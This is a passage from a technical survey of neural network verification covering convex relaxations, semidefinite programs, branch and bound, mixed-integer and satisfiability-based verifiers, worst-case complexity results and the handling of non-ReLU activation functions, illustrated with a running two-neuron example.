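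Rewriting the network doesn't always make the bounds exact either. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs as max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes this function.

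### Relaxations that pass the barrier

Part of the loss comes from looking at a neuron only through its pre-activation z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats each ReLU as a function of all the inputs to its neuron. The running example shows why this helps. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, both 0 and x1 + x2 are at most 1 + x2, and so

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2.

In the same way, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, which proves the claim. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so the paper's algorithms choose which ones to include. On a standard set of test networks, even the faster of its two algorithms verified more cases than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

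Multi-neuron relaxations use inequalities that involve several neurons at once. One in the running example is h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which holds because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both be close to 2. Computing good inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) does it for only a few neurons, chosen with the rules that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split into cases. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on digit classifiers and took 17% less time.

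*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations cannot always be exact either, even if they treat all the neurons in a layer jointly. In its example, the first part of a network maps a square of inputs to a triangle with two thin spikes, whose tips are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The second part computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from a point (u1, u2) in this set, and the smallest value it can produce is 1. But any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

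The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. This remains true when the relaxation covers any fixed number of layers at once, and when the network uses sigmoid or tanh. Mao and colleagues found that the problem can be fixed either by adding suitable neurons that leave the network's function unchanged or by dividing the input set into pieces. Adding neurons does not fix single-neuron relaxations, as the result on max(x1, x2) shows.

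### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way past the barrier is to keep track of products of neurons. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

Only the last condition is nonlinear. The method introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities and arranges these variables in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of actual products. The result is a semidefinite program, which is slower to solve than a linear program but still tractable.

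Equivalently, every quantity can be represented as a vector and every product as a dot product. A quantity's value is its vector's component along a fixed direction. The condition h·(h − z) = 0 puts h on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to z, so the value of h is at most half the sum of z's value and z's length.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their method with the same two neurons as the running example. When the inputs lie between −1 and 1, their vectors have length at most 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

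y ≤ x1 + (‖x1 + x2‖ + ‖x1 − x2‖)/2,

where the first x1 is a value and the double bars denote lengths. Either length can reach 2 on its own. But their squares add up to 2‖x1‖² + 2‖x2‖², which is at most 4, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2. Hence y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which proves the claim.

The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the layer. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, the linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only as m√d + d√m. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a four-layer digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, at a radius of 0.1. The semidefinite program failed to certify 18% of the images and the linear program failed on all of them, while an attack succeeded on 9%. Both programs used interval ranges for the inner neurons, so a linear program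 with better ranges would have done better. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) writes verification as an exact convex problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In the newest work in this line, *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) solve a simplified version. They write each pre-activation as the difference of two non-negative parts, so the products of these parts are also non-negative. Their doubly non-negative relaxation adds the condition that the matrix's entries, as well as its eigenvalues, must be at least zero.

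The relaxation is very tight on small networks. On networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and random weights, the solver matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. Across wider and deeper networks, with 100 random examples of each shape, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the shape. The older semidefinite bounds got steadily looser as the networks grew.

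To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace the large matrix with a two-column one. This makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, and a tool that reported its value as a bound would be unsound. They therefore search for a certificate that the solution is globally optimal, and in their tests the certificate never approved a wrong one. But this search currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method as a whole does not yet scale. A standard solver ran out of memory on the original problem for a network of 11 hidden layers with 11 neurons each. Nobody has shown that the relaxation stays this tight on large trained networks.

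### What each method costs and when to use it

| Method | Bounds on y in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | Two forward passes |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | About one forward pass per noise term |
| CROWN | −2 to 3 | About one backward pass per neuron |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | CROWN's cost plus gradients, at every step |
| Linear program or star set | 0 to 3 | Up to two linear programs per neuron |
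| Semidefinite program | 0 to 2.41 | Cube of the number of neurons, at every solver step |
| ReLU as a function of all its inputs | 0 to 2 | Between CROWN and a linear program, depending on how many inequalities it adds |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

CROWN is a sensible default for a network that somebody else has trained. Intervals are better inside a training loop, where the bounds must be recomputed for every batch, and for networks trained that way. They are also exact for the first layer's pre-activations, so they suffice there. If CROWN narrowly misses the required bound, α-CROWN may close the gap with a moderate amount of extra computation. Solving a linear program for every neuron is seldom worthwhile, given how little Salman and colleagues gained from 22 CPU-years. A semidefinite program makes sense for a network with at most a few hundred neurons and a property important enough to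 justify half an hour of computing.

All of these methods need an explicit formula for everything between the input and the output. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) encountered this restriction in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, with networks that choose settings for a power grid. One of their designs predicts only the generator settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to an iterative solver, which bound propagation cannot handle. The other predicts the voltage at every node, and explicit formulas then give the currents and power flows. Each operating limit depends on only a few voltages, so the verifier can ignore much of the network when checking that limit. Predicting more outputs loosens the bounds, but Giraud and colleagues still bounded the worst violation of every limit on grids with up to 793 nodes.

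When the bound is far from what the property requires, it helps to first count the unstable neurons. If there are few, splitting the problem into cases will probably work, because each case has narrower ranges and tighter relaxations. If most neurons are unstable, a smaller input set or a different network is more likely to help than a better relaxation.

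## Getting an exact answer by splitting into cases

In the running example, CROWN's bound of 3 is too loose to prove the claim y ≤ 2.5. Complete verifiers overcome this looseness by dividing the problem into cases that are each easier to bound than the whole.

ReLU networks suit this approach because each unstable neuron has just two cases. A neuron with pre-activation z and output h is either active, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. These constraints are all linear. Once a verifier picks a case for every unstable neuron, the network is a linear function on the inputs that fit those choices, and finding its largest output on them is a linear program.

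With U unstable neurons, there are up to 2^U combinations, so an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable could have about 10^90. Exact verification is practical only when the verifier can rule out nearly all of these combinations without checking them individually.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound computes a bound first and splits only where that bound is too loose. In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the search goes as follows:

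1. Without any split, the bound is y ≤ 3. Split on the sign of x1 + x2.
2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so y ≤ 2. This case is finished, although the second neuron is still unstable.
3. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x1 + x2. With the upper line for the second neuron, y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 3 at the point (1, 1). Split again, on the sign of x1 − x2.
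4. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0 as well, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
5. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0 instead, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

The three finished cases are the leaves of the search tree. Together they cover every input, so y ≤ 2 everywhere, which proves the claim. The full case analysis needed four cases, so the saving here is small. In a network with 50 unstable neurons, however, a leaf finished after ten splits covers all 2^40 combinations of the other 40 neurons' states at once.

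The search is complete because it can always continue until every neuron is fixed. At that point the linear program is exact, and if its maximum violates the property, the input that attains that maximum is a real counterexample.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a pre-activation between l and u, the constraints are

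h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into h ≤ z, so h = z, since h ≥ z also holds. Setting a = 0 gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0. Stable neurons don't need this variable.

A general-purpose solver then runs its own branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which produces exactly the triangle relaxation. In the running example, one optimal solution is the point (1, 0), with a = 0.75 for both neurons. Since 0.75 is not a whole number, the solver picks one neuron and tries a = 0 in one branch and a = 1 in the other.

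The speed of this method depends heavily on l and u. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, the average rose to 77 minutes. To get good ranges with less computation, the verifier starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons that are still unstable.

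Exact answers also showed how many errors an attack can miss. On one digit classifier at a radius of 0.4, a standard attack caused errors on 39.22% of the test images. The exact search found errors on 48.98% and proved that the network was robust on all the others. The largest network in these experiments had over 100,000 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But that network misclassified 73% of unaltered images, so the result is better evidence that the solver can handle networks of that size than that it can verify useful ones.

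### Satisfiability solving

Satisfiability solvers decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. To handle numbers, verifiers pair such a solver with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The obvious way to encode each ReLU is as "active or inactive", but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the solver may then try every combination of these cases.

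Reluplex puts off these choices. It stores z and h as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose the query asks whether y can reach 1.9 in the running example. One possible run is:

1. Start with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, raise y and the first neuron's output to 1.9.
2. The first neuron now outputs 1.9 with a pre-activation of 0. Raise the pre-activation to 1.9, which x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9 achieve.
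3. The second neuron's pre-activation is now 0.1 while its output is still 0. Raise the output to 0.1, so that y = 2.

Every constraint now holds, so the run has found the answer (1, 0.9) without splitting. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the ranges of its variables, and *Reluplex* reports that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often determined which case applied to each of the others. When the algorithm reaches a contradiction, it identifies the split responsible and may undo several splits at once.

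Even so, proving property 1 on 41 ACAS Xu networks took 1.5 million splits and more than four and a half days of computing. General-purpose tools did worse. With a limit of four hours per query, the commercial solver Gurobi answered only three of eight simple queries, while Reluplex answered each of them in under two minutes. Tjeng and colleagues later reversed that ranking on digit classifiers by changing how they prepared the problem for the solver. Their tighter mixed-integer encoding was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

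Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, appeared in 2019. NeuralSAT (2023) borrows more techniques from satisfiability solvers, which rely heavily on learning from failed branches. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) explains how this learning works for ReLUs. Suppose the solver finds that no counterexample exists with neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. It records the clause "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active" and then skips every branch that violates it.

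Such a clause comes with a short proof. In the running example's leaf where both neurons are active, a counterexample would need y > 2.5, but y = 2·x1 and x1 ≤ 1. Together these give 2.5 < 2, which is a contradiction. Anyone can check that arithmetic without trusting the solver. Gokavarapu describes planned experiments but gives no results, so it is unclear how much time this design would save.

### Bounding many branches at once

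Solving a linear program in every branch is slow, and graphics processors (GPUs) are poorly suited to it. β-CROWN (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses CROWN's linear bounds, which a GPU can compute for many branches at once.

CROWN on its own bounds a function over a box, whereas a split such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 cuts the box along a slanted line. β-CROWN accounts for the cut with a multiplier. If g ≤ 0 throughout a branch, then for any quantity f and any β ≥ 0,

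f ≤ f − β·g.

Take the branch of the running example where both neurons are inactive, so that x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The box alone gives x1 ≤ 1. With β = 1/2 for each split,

x1 ≤ x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 0.

The verifier improves the multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN improves its slopes, and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two methods.

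### Choosing where to split

A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a neuron. The order of the splits affects how many leaves the proof needs, and these differences multiply in a deep search. In the running example with CROWN's upper lines, halving the range of x1 first gives y ≤ 4/3 for negative x1, which completes the proof for that half. The other half has a bound of 8/3, and halving x2 there lowers the bound to 2.5 on both sides, so the proof takes three leaves in total. Halving x2 first gives 8/3 on both sides, so both need another split and the proof takes four leaves.

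Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, because each split narrows the range of many neurons at once. It is infeasible for a color image with 3,072 pixel values, since halving the range of each value once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers therefore split on neurons for image networks. A common rule is to split on the neuron whose relaxation loosens the final bound the most.

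Input splitting also struggles with claims that leave no slack. No finite number of such splits proves y ≤ 2 with these bounds, because the first neuron is unstable in any box around the corner (1, −1), and the bound there stays slightly above 2. Splitting on the neurons proved it with three leaves. (Smooth activation functions have no straight pieces, so splitting their range never makes them exactly linear.)

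### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for the network but excludes part of the relaxation. In the running example, adding the cutting plane h1 + h2 ≤ 2 lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without a split.

Finished branches are a useful source of cuts. If no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, then in the notation of the mixed-integer program every counterexample satisfies

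a3 + (1 − a7) ≤ 1.

This is the learned clause from satisfiability solving, rewritten as an inequality. It tightens the bounds even in branches where the verifier has not yet fixed either neuron. A method called BICCOS generates such cuts and adds them to β-CROWN.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Clip-and-Verify*, alongside that of their own addition, clipping. The table gives the share of test cases proved robust with each combination, and an upper limit on the share any verifier could prove robust.

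| Networks | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, radius 0.3 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, radius 2/255 | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100 benchmark | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet benchmark | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

Verification decides almost every case for the digit classifier, but it leaves more than 13% of cases undecided, even with every technique enabled, for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

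### Clipping the input set

Splitting narrows the ranges of neurons throughout a network, but most verifiers compute l and u for the inner neurons only once, at the start, because repeating the calculation in every branch takes too long. Clip-and-Verify, released in December 2025, updates these ranges quickly, using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

Its simpler form, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. CROWN's bound for the running example was y ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would therefore need x1 > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining strip, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper lines give

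y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

A single clipping step has proved the claim without any splits. Zhou and colleagues report that, in a network with three inner layers, updating the ranges this way takes 0.3 seconds per branch, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing them in full.

Complete clipping instead works on individual neurons. To find the smallest value of a neuron's linear bound a·x + c over the part of the box where g·x + d ≤ 0, it computes

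the maximum over β ≥ 0 of [the minimum over the box of a·x + c + β(g·x + d)].

The inner minimum has a simple formula, and the result is a piecewise-linear function of β, so sorting its breakpoints gives the exact answer. If there are several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy, even when stopped after ten iterations.

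The next table shows the number of subproblems and the total time on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the inputs.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Database networks | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

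In the first benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, and on the database networks it made the verifier slower. It helped most on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone was stable. Without clipping, the verifier did not finish in three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping, after more than a billion subproblems. For a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping succeeded, in 29 hours.

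### How hard the problem is in the worst case

All these methods can take exponential time, and complexity theory suggests this is unavoidable. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate makes a "yes" easy to check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual assumption, written P ≠ NP, is that no such algorithm exists.

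*Reluplex* argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

is 1 if "A or B or not C" is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such expression for each of m clauses counts the true ones. Asking whether the output can reach m is then the same as asking whether all the clauses can be true together, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

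In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that the conclusion was right but the proof had gaps. Network inputs can be any real numbers, and the part of the construction meant to keep them near 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x), which equals 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1. The original proof also used the counterexample as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active neurons, which anyone can check by solving a linear program.

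Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. It takes polynomial time, however, if the number of ReLUs does not exceed a fixed limit.

Wurm (2026) extends the classification to other properties in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Checking monotonicity is as hard as checking output ranges. Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's answers, is harder under standard assumptions when the trigger's values come from a finite list. If the weights are uncertain, verification becomes hard even for networks without nonlinear activation functions, because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other.

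### Approximate answers and random weights

Even approximating the exact answer is hard in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always prove a network robust up to a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons). The theorem measures a change by the sum of its sizes over all inputs, so it does not apply to the usual boxes. In the paper's experiments with boxes on small networks, the fast method Fast-Lin came within a factor of two or three of the exact radius.

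Adding a little random noise to the weights of a contrived, hard-to-verify network is not guaranteed to make exact verification easy. Noise does help the simplex method, which can take exponential time on specially built problems but runs in polynomial time on average once random noise has altered their numbers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to each of these values. It proves that no sound and complete verifier then has a polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

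The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under any assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. In the corresponding networks, the largest output is at least m/60 above or below the limit, where m is the number of clauses. The noise shifts the output by at most about m/110 on average, so it almost never changes the right answer. A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks could therefore also quickly tell the two kinds of formula apart.

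Soltanalian states that the theorem concerns the worst original network under one model of noise and doesn't predict running times for trained networks. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when the network is monotone, has a fixed number of inputs or few unstable neurons, has a special architecture, or gained wide margins in training.

### Why trained networks can be much easier

NP-completeness means that, if P ≠ NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks. It doesn't tell us whether a particular trained network is one of them, and in experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, verification time varied widely between networks. All the networks in this table classify digits, with a perturbation radius of 0.1, and the figures are averages per image.

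| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained on linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained on linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, trained on semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

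The first two networks have the same design, yet one took nearly 40 times as long because its training left more neurons unstable. The slowest network had only 500 ReLUs. It was also the only one for which the initial bounds never ruled out any wrong labels, so the solver had to consider all of them.

Even the number of unstable neurons is a poor predictor of how many cases a verifier will visit. The first network has 121 unstable neurons and so up to 2^121 combinations per image, but for at least half of the images the solver's initial calculations settled the question without any branching. The hardness results mean that no one can promise this for the next network. Someone who needs an answer by a deadline should first time the verifier on a sample of the real queries.

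## How activation functions and architecture limit what can be proved

The exact methods work because every ReLU consists of two straight pieces. This has led to a common complaint that anyone who wants a proof has to build the network out of ReLUs. The complaint can stem from three different problems with other activation functions. A tool may not support the function, there may be no known procedure that settles every question about it, or the bounds may be too loose to prove anything. A function can cause one of these problems without causing the others.

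### What the tools accept

Some tools accept only ReLU. Ladner and colleagues list two of them in the 2026 competition, Bright and nnenum. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also handles tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and the operations inside transformers. PyRAT, which came third, handles sigmoid, softmax and rounding down to a whole number. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each settled, by a proof or a counterexample, on benchmarks that use functions other than ReLU.

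| Benchmark | Functions other than ReLU | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted digits | Sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Power-grid limits | Sigmoid, squares, sine, cosine | 69 | 68 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | Softmax, products | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Traffic signs | Sign | 45 | 36 | 1 |

The sign function is piecewise linear, with an output of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks that use it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, and the other nine may also be false. The function's jump at zero still makes proofs difficult, because a sign neuron whose input range contains zero can output either −1 or 1, however narrow that range is.

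Sometimes the only obstacle to verifying a network is missing software support. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a pair of networks that send images over a radio link. They wanted to bound the error of the decoder, which rebuilds the image from a noisy signal, but existing tools did not support two of the decoder's components.

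One was PReLU, which outputs z for positive z and a·z for negative z, with a slope a that training sets. Replacing it with ReLU would have cost 1.78 to 2.22 decibels of image quality, which corresponds to a mean squared error 50% to 67% higher. Le and colleagues extended α-CROWN's relaxation instead. If a lies between 0 and 1, the upper line again joins the two end points of the graph, and any line through the origin with a slope between a and 1 is a valid lower bound. The upper line is farthest from the function at z = 0, where the gap is

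(1 − a)·u|l|/(u − l).

The gap is largest for ReLU, where a is 0, so the function that the tools rejected is easier to bound than ReLU, which they accepted.

The other component was the transposed convolution, an operation that enlarges an image. It is linear, so it poses no mathematical difficulty for bound propagation, but Le and colleagues replaced it with a step that copies each value into a block, followed by an ordinary convolution, and retrained the network. The retrained network lost at most 0.35 decibels.

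After these changes the tool could process the decoder, but its bounds were still useless for the largest model. The bound on the mean absolute error stayed above 1 at every noise level, and fell to 0.08 only after retraining made the network less sensitive to its input. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the received symbols by the same angle, but encoding that error as separate intervals lets each symbol rotate differently. Le and colleagues instead put the rotation into an extra linear layer with two inputs, which lowered the median bound by up to 41%. In a test with real radios, the worst error they observed was 0.082, and the certified bound was 0.128.

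### What can be decided exactly

Exact verification extends to any activation function with finitely many straight pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) gives the details for star sets. It covers leaky ReLU (like PReLU, but with a fixed slope), the unit step, and hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which replace the S-shaped curves with a sloping line between two flat ones. The exact algorithm splits the set wherever a neuron's function changes pieces and applies the matching linear map to each part. If hard tanh replaced ReLU in the running example, there would be up to nine combinations of cases instead of four, and each would still be a linear program.

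In tanh and sigmoid networks, splitting never leads to a linear program, so the search is not guaranteed to end. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is guaranteed to finish with the right answer on such networks. They linked this gap to an old problem in logic.

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finite time. Questions about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication, comparisons and phrases such as "for every x" and "there is an x". In the 1950s the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether such questions remain decidable when they can also include the exponential function e^x. The problem was still open when Isac and colleagues wrote their paper.

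An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks, because y = sigmoid(x) means the same as

(e^x + 1)·y = e^x.

A verifier could therefore rewrite the whole network as a formula with exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) had already used this fact to conclude that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. It also proved, without assuming the conjecture, that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their weights.

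Isac and colleagues added the converse, that a complete verifier would solve Tarski's problem. Their verifier must handle ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1). Together these functions can express the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. For x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because the terms containing ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. A query can state an inverse by asking for a number a with sigmoid(a) = x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the query can then express multiplication and, with some more work, everything that Tarski's problem requires.

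This proof relies on NLReLU, which few designers use. It leaves open whether networks with only sigmoid and tanh are equally hard to verify, and Isac and colleagues planned to look for a proof that doesn't use NLReLU.

Allowing a small tolerance removes the obstacle. A verifier asked whether the output can reach 0 may instead answer whether it can reach −ε. Isac and colleagues point out that this version is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. *Verisig* likewise found that the problem becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed slightly. If a claimed limit on the output holds with some margin, a verifier can prove it by using sufficiently narrow pieces. If some inputs clearly violate the limit, a fine enough search finds one. The verifier can run forever only if the limit equals the true maximum.

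### The running example with tanh

Replacing ReLU with tanh in the running example gives

y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1.

The largest value is 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.523, at the point (1, 0). Interval arithmetic on the whole square gives 2·tanh(2) ≈ 1.928. Cutting the range of x2 into equal parts and taking the worst part improves the bound:

| Parts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
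|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on y | 1.928 | 1.726 | 1.667 | 1.610 | 1.571 | 1.530 |

With n parts, where n is at least 2, one part with the highest bound is where x2 runs from 0 to 2/n, and its bound is tanh(1 + 2/n) + tanh(1). If the verifier keeps halving the parts, it needs 4 of them to prove y ≤ 1.7, 16 to prove y ≤ 1.6 and 128 to prove y ≤ 1.53. No number of parts proves y ≤ 2·tanh(1), because 2/n is always greater than zero.

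Linear bounds do much better here. On the range from −2 to 2, tanh never rises above its tangent line at z = 1:

tanh(z) ≤ tanh(1) + s(z − 1), where s ≈ 0.42 is the slope of the curve at 1.

Adding this bound for the two neurons cancels x2 and gives

y ≤ 2·tanh(1) + 2s(x1 − 1) ≤ 2·tanh(1).

This is exact and requires no splitting. For the ReLU version of the example, the same kind of calculation gave 3 when the true maximum was 2. A curved function can therefore have tighter linear bounds than ReLU. But the result depends on where the line touches the curve. The tangent that also passes through the curve's left end, at z = −2, touches it near z = 0.77 and gives y ≤ 1.561. In a deep network, nobody knows the best points in advance, and one line per neuron is rarely enough.

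### Branching on curved functions

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to functions without straight pieces. GenBaB picks a neuron whose input lies between l and u, chooses a point p, and creates two subproblems with the input ranges [l, p] and [p, u]. It then bounds the function with new, tighter lines in each subproblem. As in β-CROWN, multipliers include the split constraints in the calculation of the bound.

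For ReLU, the only sensible split point p is 0. For other functions, the midpoint of the input range is often a poor choice. If a tanh neuron's input runs from −1 to 5, splitting at the midpoint, 2, leaves nearly all of the curve's bend on one side. GenBaB picks the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. During verification it looks up the closest range, so the optimization happens only once per model.

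The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the full bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB reuses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would improve the bound.

Some operations have two inputs, such as the multiplications in an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory. Both of the multiplied values depend on the network's input, and the same value may be used in a multiplication and a tanh. GenBaB therefore splits the value's range, which tightens the bounds on every operation that uses it, and chooses the splitting point by adding up the areas for all those operations.

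The gain was largest on strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, Shi and colleagues raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which settled 68 of 69 instances on the power-grid benchmark. That benchmark contains the kinds of function GenBaB was built for.

### Attention and normalization

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In its attention layers, each token computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores s_1, …, s_K of one token into positive weights that add up to 1:

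weight_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

A self-attention layer outputs an average of the value vectors, weighted by a softmax of the dot products between queries and keys. Perturbing the image changes the queries, keys and values together, so the layer multiplies uncertain numbers by each other twice, once before the softmax and once after.

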